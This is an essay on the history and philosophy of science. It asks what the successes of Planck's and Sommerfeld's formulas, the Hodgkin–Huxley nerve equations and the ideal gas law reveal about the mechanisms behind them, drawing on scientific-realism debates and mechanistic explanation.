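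In 1900, Rubens and Kurlbaum measured across a much wider range (*On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, 1901). They bounced the radiation off six surfaces of rock salt, which reflects wavelengths near 51 micrometres strongly and most others poorly, so little else reached their detector. They varied the temperature of the source from −188 °C to about 1,500 °C. The table compares some of their readings with the values from three formulas. Readings are relative to a source at 20 °C, so colder sources give negative numbers.

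| Temperature (°C) | Measured | Wien | Lummer–Jahnke | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −188 | −20.6 | −107.5 | −24.5 | −21.9 |
| −80 | −11.8 | −48.0 | −13.5 | −12.0 |
| 250 | 31.0 | 63.5 | 31 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 96 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 1,500 | 196.8 | 147.5 | 198 | 200 |

Rubens and Kurlbaum scaled all the formulas to agree at 1,000 °C, so the table tests how the intensity changes with temperature, not its absolute size. Wien's law fails badly because the intensity it predicts approaches a ceiling as the temperature rises, and the measured intensity had already reached that ceiling at 1,474 °C.

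Max Planck's formula was only weeks old. The encyclopedia entry *Rubens, Heinrich (Henri Leopold)* says that Rubens told him about the long-wavelength results on 7 October 1900 and that Planck found the formula the same day. It differs from Wien's by a single term:

*E* = *A*λ<sup>−5</sup>/(e<sup>*B*/λ*T*</sup> − 1)

In modern notation, *B*/λ*T* is *x* = *h*ν/*kT*, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and *h* and *k* are the Planck and Boltzmann constants. Dividing Wien's formula by Planck's gives 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>. At 1,773 K (1,500 °C) and a wavelength of 1 micrometre, this ratio is 0.9997, so no experiment of the time could have distinguished the formulas. At the same temperature, the ratio is about 0.8 at 5 micrometres and about 0.15 at 51. In *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum* (1900), Planck concluded that Wien's law was at most a limiting case for short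 wavelengths and low temperatures.

Planck did not yet have a mechanism either. The formula of Lummer and Jahnke, with two exponents chosen to fit earlier data, did about as well in the new experiment, and Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's because it was simpler. He derived it that December by assuming that the oscillators exchanging energy with the radiation do so in units of *h*ν. In the modern version of the argument, an oscillator's average energy is

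*h*ν/(e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1) = *h*ν(e<sup>−*x*</sup> + e<sup>−2*x*</sup> + e<sup>−3*x*</sup> + …)

Wien's law keeps only the first term, so it is accurate when *x* is large and the others are negligible. Wien was wrong about what emits the radiation, but he got this term right because his thermodynamics was correct and the exponential he borrowed from gas molecules also describes how likely an oscillator is to hold a given amount of energy.

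### The Bohr–Sommerfeld atom

Hydrogen emits light at a few sharp wavelengths, called *lines*. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths λ of the visible lines fit the formula 1/λ = *R*(1/2² − 1/*n*²), where *R* is a constant and *n* = 3, 4, 5 and so on. The formula described the wavelengths, but nobody knew what mechanism produced them.

In 1913, Niels Bohr proposed that hydrogen's single electron circles the nucleus like a planet. He allowed only orbits in which its angular momentum is a whole number *n* times *h*/2π. Balancing the electrical attraction against the force needed to hold the electron in its orbit then gives the energies

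*E*<sub>*n*</sub> = −13.6 *Z*²/*n*² electronvolts

where *Z* is the charge of the nucleus, 1 for hydrogen. An electron that drops to a lower level emits light with a frequency equal to the energy difference divided by *h*. Drops to the second level produce Balmer's lines, and Bohr could calculate *R* from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant.

He also claimed some lines that others had attributed to hydrogen. He assigned them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons, for which *Z* = 2 and every energy should be four times as large. Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016, too far from 4 to be an error. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas it moves slightly as the electron orbits, and a heavy helium nucleus moves less than a hydrogen nucleus. With this correction, the ratio is

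4 × (1 + *m*/*M*<sub>H</sub>)/(1 + *m*/*M*<sub>He</sub>) = 4.0016

where *m* is the electron's mass and the two *M*s are the masses of the nuclei.

Albert Michelson found in 1887 that hydrogen's lines have a *fine structure* of closely spaced components (Suslov, *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*). Arnold Sommerfeld explained this structure in 1916. He had already allowed elliptical orbits, with one whole number *k* for the angular momentum and another for the in-and-out motion. The two numbers add up to Bohr's *n*, and the energy depends only on their sum, so a circle and an ellipse with the same *n* have equal energies.

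Sommerfeld then included relativity, in which the electron's mass increases with its speed. An electron on an ellipse moves fastest near the nucleus, and the change in its mass makes the whole ellipse slowly turn. The energy now depends slightly on the shape of the orbit:

*E* = *mc*²[1 + α²*Z*²/(*n* − *k* + √(*k*² − α²*Z*²))²]<sup>−1/2</sup>

Here α is about 1/137, *c* is the speed of light, and *E* includes the electron's rest energy *mc*². For hydrogen's second level, the formula gives two energies that differ by about 0.000045 electronvolts. The gap grows with the fourth power of *Z*, so it is sixteen times as large in ionised helium, where Paschen measured it and found that it matched Sommerfeld's prediction.

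Twelve years later, Paul Dirac published a relativistic quantum theory of the electron. It has no orbits, but it gives exactly the same formula for the energies. In 1947, Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a tiny effect that the formula leaves out. Two states that should have the same energy according to the formula actually differ by about a tenth of the fine-structure gap.

### How a theory without spin got the levels right

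The agreement is strange because Dirac's electron has *spin*, a built-in angular momentum of half the unit *h*/2π, and textbooks explain most of the fine structure by the interaction between the spin and the electron's motion. Sommerfeld did not know about spin or that electrons behave as waves.

Keppeler, in *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations*, traces the effects of these two omissions. He uses an approximation to Dirac's theory that still has classical orbits, so he can compare it directly with Sommerfeld's rules. An electron wave shifts slightly each time the motion along the orbit turns back. For the wave to join up with itself, ½ has to be added to each of Sommerfeld's whole numbers. Spin adds or subtracts another amount, which depends on how far the spin axis rotates during one cycle. This amount would be an awkward fraction in most systems, but in hydrogen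 the axis rotates exactly once, so the amount is ½, and the two halves add up to a whole number or cancel.

The table shows the effect on hydrogen's second level.

| Included in the calculation | Allowed angular momenta (units of *h*/2π) | Gap compared with Dirac's |
|---|---|---|
| Neither waves nor spin (Sommerfeld) | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Waves only | ½ and 1½ | 8/3 |
| Waves and spin | 1 and 2 | 1 |

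The middle row matches a relativistic wave equation without spin, which makes the gap too large by a factor of 8/3, as *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld* (2025) notes. So adding wave mechanics to Sommerfeld's theory without also adding spin would have made its result much worse.

Keppeler calls the cancellation a "freak of nature", but Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, disagrees. In Dirac's full theory, spin follows from making quantum mechanics relativistic, so nobody can remove it and see what remains. Sommerfeld's turning ellipses likewise follow from making his mechanics relativistic. Vickers relies on the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, who showed that changing viewpoint to stop the ellipses from turning has an exact counterpart in Dirac's solution. On this reading, the theories agree because they share a mathematical structure.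 Granovskii (2004), in *Sommerfeld formula and Dirac's theory*, instead attributes the agreement to a mistake by Sommerfeld, so there is no settled explanation.

Keppeler points out that Sommerfeld's theory gives the wrong number of hydrogen states at each energy. In the lowest level, for example, it has one state where Dirac's theory has two. A list of the energies doesn't reveal this error, but a magnetic field can, by separating states that otherwise have the same energy.

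### Where the orbits failed

The orbit theory predicted that a magnetic field would split a spectral line into three. Many lines, in hydrogen and other elements, split differently, which is known as the *anomalous Zeeman effect*. The two yellow lines of sodium, for example, split into four and six. Physicists found numerical rules for these patterns, often with half-integers in them, but could not derive the rules from orbits. Explaining them required spin, which George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed in 1925.

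The failure with neutral helium was more basic, because helium has only one more electron than the atoms Bohr had explained. Removing one of its two electrons takes 24.6 electronvolts. In 1923, Hendrik Kramers calculated this energy for the most promising arrangement of orbits, and his result was almost 4 electronvolts too low.

The theory also did not determine how bright a line should be. The energy levels fix the possible frequencies, but predicting brightness also requires rules for which jumps between levels occur and how often. If every jump occurred, hydrogen would have lines that experimenters did not see. Vickers cites the historian Helge Kragh, who counted six versions of Sommerfeld's theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in their rules for the jumps. None of the six fitted all the data. Most physicists were not worried, and in February 1925 Werner Heisenberg still thought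 the theory of the hydrogen atom was in good shape. A year later, Bohr wrote that physicists would not have been tempted to apply mechanics so crudely without the formula's exact agreement with experiment.

### What success proves

*Scientific realists* hold that a theory's success, especially in predicting something new, is good evidence that the theory is at least approximately true. Otherwise, they argue, its success would be a miracle. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) challenges this view with a list of once-successful theories whose central objects do not exist, including the caloric theory, phlogiston chemistry and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy.

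The speed of sound is weaker support for Laudan than it first appears. Caloric gave Laplace a good number in 1816 only because of a faulty measurement, and by 1823 he no longer needed it. Wien's formula succeeded in a range where it is almost the same as Planck's, so its success was little evidence for his molecules. Sommerfeld's formula is a much harder case for realists. It was new and extremely precise, and it came from a theory with orbits that do not exist. Vickers had judged in an earlier paper, *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, that a realist explanation of it was almost certainly impossible.

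John Worrall proposed in 1989 that a theory's mathematical structure survives when the theory is replaced, a view called *structural realism*. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, which physicists still use although they no longer believe in the ether, the medium in which Fresnel thought light travelled. Structural realism fits Laplace's formula and Sommerfeld's, which both survived unchanged. It fits Wien's law only in part, since anyone who trusted the equation in 1896 would have been wrong by 85 percent at 51 micrometres.

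Carnot's limit is still correct, although the equation behind it, that the heat entering an ideal engine equals the heat leaving it, is false. The two amounts are equal only after each is divided by the temperature at which the heat is transferred. Nobody could have known this in 1824. Clausius later developed the ratio of heat to temperature into *entropy*.

An equation can stay the same while its meaning changes. Sommerfeld's *k* measured the angular momentum of an orbit, while the same number in Dirac's formula combines orbital motion and spin. Stemeroff (2022) objects more generally that an equation represents something physical only within a wider theory, and that theory may later be abandoned.

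Other realists credit only the premises used in a successful derivation. Stathis Psillos defends this view and applies it to caloric, arguing that Laplace's result for the speed of sound did not depend on heat being a fluid. Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to the theory's successes. Psillos seems to be right about the 1823 calculation, and Chang about the 1816 one.

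A correct conclusion does not justify crediting every premise used to derive it. Carnot derived a correct limit on the efficiency of heat engines using the conservation of caloric, which is false. A more defensible rule would credit only the premises that the conclusion requires. Clausius and Thomson showed that Carnot's limit does not require caloric by proving it another way. Wien's formula likewise required the exponential, but not his assumptions about molecules.

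Sommerfeld's derivation is hard to sort in this way. Vickers argues that the energy levels support the mathematics much more strongly than the orbits, though he doubts that anyone in 1916 could have separated the two cleanly. He also notes that physicists could easily have tried adding ½ to both of Sommerfeld's whole numbers. In the theory without relativity, this change leaves Bohr's energies the same, which was a reason not to put much trust in the exact form of the rule.

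But with relativity included, the same change makes the fine-structure gap 8/3 times too large. A physicist who tried it in 1916 would have compared the result with Paschen's measurements and concluded that the orbital angular momentum must be a whole number of units, starting from one, although it is actually zero in hydrogen's lowest level.

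## What changed when physiologists could observe single ion channels?

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predicted the shape and speed of a nerve impulse. They based the form of the equations on a picture of charged particles moving in the nerve's membrane, but warned readers not to take the equations' success as evidence for that picture. They had measured the total current through a large area of membrane, which is the sum of tiny currents through many separate pores, called *ion channels*. Nobody could observe individual channels until the 1970s.

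### The nerve impulse and the voltage clamp

A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre called an *axon*. The axon's membrane separates two salt solutions, with more sodium outside and more potassium inside. At rest, the inside is roughly 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. A stimulus can *depolarize* the membrane, or make the inside less negative. Beyond a threshold, sodium ions rush in. Their positive charge depolarizes the membrane further, which lets in more sodium, and the inside briefly becomes positive. The membrane then stops letting sodium in and lets potassium out, which makes the inside negative again. This swing of about 100 millivolts is the nerve impulse, or *action potential*. It travels because each active stretch of axon depolarizes the next.

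Hodgkin and Huxley found in 1939 that the inside of a nerve fibre becomes positive during an action potential. Huxley (2002), in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, recalls that they published four possible explanations in 1945 and that all four were wrong.

Nerve impulses were difficult to study partly because the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross it, and the ions that cross change the voltage. The *voltage clamp*, which Hodgkin and Huxley first used in 1948, prevents this feedback by using an electronic circuit to hold the voltage at a chosen value while the experimenter records the current. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre wide, so they could run an electrode along the inside. To separate the sodium current from the potassium current, they repeated measurements in seawater with choline in place of sodium.

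When physiologists suddenly depolarized the membrane and held the voltage constant, the sodium current rose after a short delay but still died away within milliseconds. Physiologists call the rise *activation* and the decline *inactivation*. The potassium current rose more slowly and lasted.

### The equations of 1952

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, wrote the sodium current as

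*I* = *g* *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*)

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *E* is the voltage at which sodium has no net tendency to cross, and *g* is the largest possible sodium conductance, or current per unit of voltage. The variables *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1. Depolarization makes *m* rise and *h* fall, and each obeys an equation of the form

d*m*/d*t* = α(1 − *m*) − β*m*

in which α and β depend only on the voltage. For a depolarization of 100 millivolts at 6 °C, *m* covers about 63 percent of the distance to its new value in 0.13 milliseconds, while *h* needs a full millisecond. The product *m*³*h* therefore rises quickly and then falls.

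Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively suggested that the membrane has sites where sodium can cross only if three charged particles have moved to the inner side and a fourth isn't blocking the way. In this picture, *m* is the fraction of activating particles on the inner side, and *h* is the fraction of inactivating particles on the outer side, where they don't block sodium. If the particles move independently, the chance that a site is open is *m* × *m* × *m* × *h*. At rest, *m* is about 0.05, so all three activating particles are in place at only about one site in 7,000.

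Hodgkin and Huxley chose the cube because sodium conductance rises with a delay but falls without one. Three particles must all arrive before sodium can cross, but the departure of any one stops it. For potassium they used the fourth power of a similar variable. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they judged the improvement not worth the extra complication. They also considered describing the sodium conductance with one variable and a more complicated equation, but preferred two variables because these were easier to apply.

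Hodgkin and Huxley had already given up one mechanism, their 1949 proposal that negatively charged carrier molecules ferry sodium across the membrane. It agreed reasonably well with the current 0.2 milliseconds after a depolarization. But the carriers would have to move inward before they could bring in any sodium, and this movement of negative charge would first produce a large outward current. The voltage clamp showed no such current.

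Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the constants in their equations to voltage-clamp records alone, then calculated what an unclamped axon would do. To find the speed of the impulse, they had to guess a value and solve the equations step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried another value.

| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
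| Speed of the impulse (metres per second) | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Depolarization needed to start an impulse (millivolts) | 6 | 8 |
| Peak conductance of the membrane (millisiemens per cm²) | 31 to 53, depending on conditions | about 40 |

The equations also correctly predicted that an axon cannot fire again immediately after an impulse, and that it can fire when a current that was making its inside more negative suddenly stops. But the calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, and too much potassium crossed the membrane, an excess that Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

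This is an impressive record for equations that nobody had adjusted to fit impulses. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that this success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form could have described the voltage-clamp data, and would probably have predicted the impulse, equally well. They claimed only that fairly simple voltage-controlled changes in permeability are enough to explain the impulse. The philosopher Carl Craver takes their warning to mean that the equations describe those changes without explaining them.

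### The current from the moving charges

If the picture of charged particles is right, the particles should produce a small electric current as they move, because they carry charge, even if no sodium crosses. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current at the voltage where the sodium current is zero and found none. They concluded that it could hardly exceed a few percent of the largest sodium current.

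*Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023) describes how Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla recorded this *gating current* in the squid axon in 1973. They replaced the sodium with ions that cannot cross and blocked the sodium pathway with a toxin. The current that charges the membrane itself was still present, and it is much larger than the gating current. Because it reverses when the voltage step reverses, they could cancel it by adding the responses to matching positive and negative steps. The remaining current was about 2 percent of the maximum sodium current.

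The moving charges existed, but they did not move as the equations assumed. If three independent particles each return at rate *k* when the voltage goes back to rest, the gating current should fade as e<sup>−*kt*</sup>. The sodium current should fade as e<sup>−3*kt*</sup>, three times as fast, because one departing particle is enough to close a site. The measured sodium current faded only about 1.2 times as fast as the gating current. Later models obtained this ratio by dropping the assumption of independence and treating activation as a chain of steps.

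Hodgkin and Huxley had pictured negative charges moving inward, but chemical experiments on channel proteins later showed that positive charges move outward. Both movements produce the same electric current, so no electrical recording could have distinguished them.

### Inactivation waits for activation

In the 1952 equations, *h* does not depend on *m*, so inactivation starts as soon as the voltage changes, whether or not any site has opened. Armstrong and Bezanilla found several kinds of evidence against this in the 1970s. *Evolution of our understanding of the sodium channel fast inactivation* (Liu, Amaya-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews that evidence.

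Armstrong and his colleagues had discovered that pronase, an enzyme that digests proteins, abolishes inactivation but not activation when it flows through the inside of the axon. Armstrong and Bezanilla compared the sodium current with and without pronase and found that inactivation normally begins late and seems to require some activation first.

The gating current gave further evidence against the idea that a separate charged particle causes inactivation. Such a particle should have made part of the gating current develop at the same speed as inactivation, but no part did. The inactivated state also held in place much of the charge that had moved during activation. After a depolarization of less than a millisecond, nearly all of the charge moved back promptly. After more than ten milliseconds, only about a third did, and that proportion fell at the same rate as inactivation developed. Armstrong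 and Bezanilla concluded that inactivation depends on voltage mainly because activation does.

This contradicts the 1952 picture, in which *m* and *h* are independent, and no description of what the particles are made of could remove the contradiction. The equations still fit the sodium current because a process that starts soon after activation can produce nearly the same curve as one that starts at the same time.

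### One channel at a time

In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre and recorded the current through the small patch of membrane under its tip. They used a chemical to open the channels. *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp* (2025) describes the result as a series of steps of random length. Each channel was either open or closed and switched abruptly between the two. The smooth currents that physiologists had recorded from whole cells were sums of many such steps.

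A sum can hide what the individual channels do. Suppose each channel waits for a random time after a depolarization, opens once, and then inactivates. If it opens at an average rate *a* and inactivates at an average rate *b*, the chance that it is open at time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = *a*(e<sup>−*at*</sup> − e<sup>−*bt*</sup>)/(*b* − *a*)

Exchanging *a* and *b* changes the size of the result but not its shape over time. An experimenter who sees only the total current usually doesn't know how many channels contribute, so the difference in size doesn't help tell the two cases apart. The table gives an example with rates of 5 and 1 per millisecond.

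| | 100 channels that open quickly and close slowly | 500 channels that open late and close quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before opening | 0.2 ms | 1 ms |
| Average time open | 1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Channels open after 0.4 ms | 67 | 67 |
| Channels open after 1 ms | 45 | 45 |
| Channels open after 2 ms | 17 | 17 |

Two groups of channels can produce the same total current at every moment for different reasons. In the first group, the current declines slowly because open channels are slow to inactivate. In the second, each channel inactivates almost immediately after opening, and the current lasts only because some channels are still opening for the first time. An experimenter can easily tell the two cases apart by recording from one channel, repeating the same voltage step many times, and measuring how long the channel takes to open and how long it stays open.

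Aldrich, Corey and Stevens (1983), in *A reinterpretation of mammalian sodium channel gating based on single channel recording*, made such recordings from mouse nerve-tumour cells and found something close to the second case. The channels tended to open late and inactivate soon afterwards, so the slow decline of the total current mostly reflected slow activation. The speed of inactivation from the open state also depended little on voltage, as Armstrong and Bezanilla had concluded. Aldrich and Stevens (1987), in *Voltage-dependent gating of single sodium channels from mammalian neuroblastoma cells*, later compared the waiting times and open times with the predictions of several rival models.

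The 1983 recordings came from mouse channels, which may behave differently from squid channels, so they could not refute the account of the squid axon on their own. The evidence from gating currents, however, came from squid. The balance between late opening and slow closing also varies with voltage, so one pattern may not hold everywhere.

### The search for the blocking particle

Hodgkin and Huxley's guess that something blocks the flow of sodium from the inside lasted longer. In 1977, Armstrong and Bezanilla proposed that a part of the channel hangs from it like a ball on a chain and plugs the open pore. In *Biophysical and Molecular Mechanisms of Shaker Potassium Channel Inactivation*, Hoshi, Zagotta and Aldrich found a candidate for such a part in a potassium channel from fruit flies. Their results suggest that a region near one end of the protein inactivates the open channel by interacting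 with it. In 1992, West and colleagues traced the inactivation of sodium channels to three neighbouring amino acids, which they thought belonged to a hinged lid rather than a ball. Channels without these amino acids did not inactivate. Adding a short protein fragment that contained them restored inactivation, which seemed to prove that they plug the pore.

But in 2018, the first detailed structure of a mammalian sodium channel showed the three amino acids in a pocket beside the pore. The experiment with the fragment had been misleading because the fragment restored the channel's behaviour without restoring the process that normally causes it. Liu and colleagues point out that the fragment behaved like a foreign object stuck in an open channel, and that it also worked on channels whose own three amino acids were intact.

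The review proposes that the three amino acids act like a key. When they enter the pocket, nearby parts of the channel turn and close a separate gate. The group that wrote the review tested this by making the gate's bulky parts smaller. About 60 percent of the gating charge still became stuck, as it does in normal inactivation, but the channel kept leaking. This is good evidence that the key and the gate are different parts, though the review lists several open questions about how they work.

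The exponents 4 and 3 in Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations seem to have been right. Potassium channels have four similar subunits, and three of the sodium channel's four sections control activation. Catacuzzeno and colleagues call the exponents a remarkable prediction. They were partly luck, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to save work and thought a higher one might fit better.

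### What the equations are still used for

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations remain the textbook model of how a nerve impulse starts and travels, as *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* (2019) notes. Researchers also use them to calculate how nerve cells respond to stimulation. For example, *A computational modelling study of excitation of neuronal cells with triboelectric nanogenerators* (2022) uses them to model cells stimulated by small devices that generate electricity from movement.

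This use of the equations does not require a correct account of each channel. The voltage across a large membrane depends on the total current, which the equations give accurately under the conditions for which their constants were chosen. They are less reliable for predicting the effect of a drug or mutation that alters one step in a channel's cycle, because their steps do not correspond to those the channel goes through.

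### A microprocessor as a test case

Single-channel recordings were so useful partly because physiologists had rival explanations that predicted different waiting times and open times. Without such rivals, even a complete record of every part may not reveal much. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502 processor, whose design is fully known. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of all 3,510 of its switching transistors, so Jonas and Kording could record or change any of them.

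Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after a *lesion*, or damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time into the "on" state and starting a game. They counted the game as no longer working if the system failed to draw its first picture. They did this for Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Of the lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Someone who did not know the design might conclude that a transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong if its lesion stops only that game.

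But no transistor on the chip has that job. Transistors form small circuits that perform simple operations such as adding two numbers, and any program can use them. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong subtracts before drawing its first picture. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop Donkey Kong and not the other two games, but it would also stop any other program that subtracts. Researchers can't notice this if they test only three games and end the test at the first picture. A transistor stuck in the "on" state may also send false signals to its neighbours, so a game can fail even if it did not need that transistor's normal output. Similar problems affect ablation in neural networks, where researchers disable a component to find out what it does.

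It would still be correct to report that Donkey Kong does not start when this transistor is stuck on, but inferring the transistor's function from that result would be a mistake.

Other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the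 signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognize these matches only because they already knew the signals.

There are good reasons to doubt how far these results apply to brains, and Jonas and Kording raise many of them. Neurons are noisy, vary in type, and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains may also divide their work more cleanly into regions, and they evolved, whereas a few engineers designed the chip. Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to study, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. That is convincing for noise and access to data, but less so for how the work is divided, because lesions could be more informative in a brain if its regions are more specialized.

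Another objection is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively, whereas real neuroscientists start with hypotheses and design tasks to isolate one ability. The two researchers largely accept this. They had only whole games to work with, and they expect they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also think a better theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched the chip for one.

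## When is an explanation that leaves out detail still correct?

An explanation of a microprocessor in terms of adders and registers leaves out most of what its transistors do, yet engineers consider it correct. Philosophers of science disagree about what justifies this. Some require the explanation's variables to correspond to parts of the system, others require only that the missing details make no difference, and a few care only about predictions. The ideal gas law is useful for comparing these views because physicists know which details it leaves out and when they start to matter.

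### What the gas law leaves out

The law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and absolute temperature *T* of a gas to its number of molecules *N*:

*PV* = *NkT*

where *k* is the Boltzmann constant. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, each with its own position and velocity, and none of these appear in the law. It also leaves out how heavy the molecules are, how much space they take up and how strongly they attract one another.

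A derivation shows why the mass drops out. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. It hits a given wall once every 2*L*/*v* and transfers momentum 2*mv* each time, so its average push on the wall is *mv*²/*L*. Adding up the pushes of all *N* molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of *N*/*V* times the average of *mv*². At a given temperature this average is *kT* for molecules of any mass, so *PV* = *NkT*.

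For example, a xenon atom is 33 times as heavy as a helium atom. At the same temperature, it moves at 1/5.7 of the speed. It therefore hits the wall 1/5.7 as often but transfers 5.7 times as much momentum with each hit, so the two effects cancel.

The derivation also treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is a good approximation when they are far apart. In carbon dioxide at 40 °C and 1 bar (roughly atmospheric pressure), they are about 3.5 nanometres apart, or ten times their width. At 100 bar, they are only half a nanometre apart. The table compares the densities calculated from the law with the real ones.

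| Gas | Density from the gas law (kg/m³) | Actual density (kg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 40 °C, 1 bar | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| Carbon dioxide, 40 °C, 100 bar | 169 | 629 |
| Hydrogen, 15 °C, 1 bar | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Hydrogen, 15 °C, 700 bar | 59 | 40 |

Attraction between molecules packs carbon dioxide much more tightly than the ideal gas law predicts. Hydrogen molecules attract one another only weakly. At 700 bar, the pressure in a hydrogen car's tank, the space the molecules take up matters more than their attraction, so the tank holds a third less gas than the law predicts.

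In 1873 Johannes van der Waals put both details into the equation:

*P* = *NkT*/(*V* − *Nb*) − *aN*²/*V*²

Here *b* stands for the space a molecule takes up and *a* for the strength of the attraction. For carbon dioxide at 629 kg/m³ and 40 °C, the ideal law gives a pressure of 372 bar and van der Waals's equation gives about 210. The actual pressure is 100 bar, so his equation is closer but still too high by a factor of about two.

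### Mapping models onto mechanisms

David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Philosophers call this requirement *model-to-mechanism mapping*, or 3M. As quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), it requires the model's variables to correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to correspond to causal relations among the components. The derivation of the gas law from bouncing molecules meets this requirement, but the law by itself does not.

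The main argument for 3M is that knowing the mechanism gives people more control. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, says an explanation answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap. Only three of seven learned to do it, apparently by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap no longer worked, they kept following the rule. This did them no harm, but it suggests they had learned a regularity without understanding the trap.

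Craver also distinguishes between *how-possibly* models, which describe parts that could produce the behaviour, and *how-actually* models, which describe the parts that do. For instance, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Isaac Newton gave a how-possibly model of gases when he proved that stationary particles would obey Boyle's law if they repelled their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to distance. He left open whether real gases consist of such particles. The model is wrong because gas molecules actually move about freely, not because it leaves out so much detail.

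Mechanists allow explanations to leave out detail. Craver accepts incomplete models, which he calls sketches, and thinks a complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone. He worries more about words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can hide that nobody knows what a part does. These words are also common in descriptions of neural networks.

Critics object that 3M excludes some good explanations. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf argues that some models of abilities such as object recognition meet the usual standards for explanations without being mechanistic.

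### Networks as models of the brain

Artificial neural networks also seem to fail the 3M requirement as models of the brain, because their units do not fire in spikes and their training is unlike biological learning. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose an expanded version, *3M++*, that some networks can meet. Their main example is a type of network that recognizes objects in images, which they use to explain part of the primate visual system. In interpretability research, the network is instead the thing to explain.

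They first require a model to be *runnable*, meaning that it must produce the behaviour when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. This limits how much the model can leave out. For example, a diagram with one box for each brain area may be informative, but it doesn't meet this requirement because it can't recognize a face.

The second requirement concerns how to compare the model with a brain. No two monkeys have exactly matching neurons, so neuroscientists already need a way to translate between animals. In the higher visual areas they often treat the response of each neuron in one monkey as a weighted sum of responses in another:

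*n*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = *a*<sub>1*i*</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *a*<sub>2*i*</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …

Here *n*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the response of neuron *i* in the first monkey to image *x*, the *s* terms are responses in the second monkey, and the *a* terms are fixed weights. Cao and Yamins require the translation from model to monkey to be the same kind as the translation between monkeys, and they do not expect a model to predict one monkey's responses better than another monkey's responses do.

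This second requirement rules out some models that run well. A network with one enormous layer can approximate anything a network with many layers computes, but it lacks the visual system's separate stages, and weighted sums could not produce them.

Cao and Yamins admit that nobody yet knows whether weighted sums are the right translation. They suspect this kind of translation is too permissive, because a weighted sum can change the proportion of neurons that respond to faces. Matching responses are also weaker evidence than 3M seems to require, since two systems can respond alike to the same images even if their parts affect one another differently.

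### Details that make no difference

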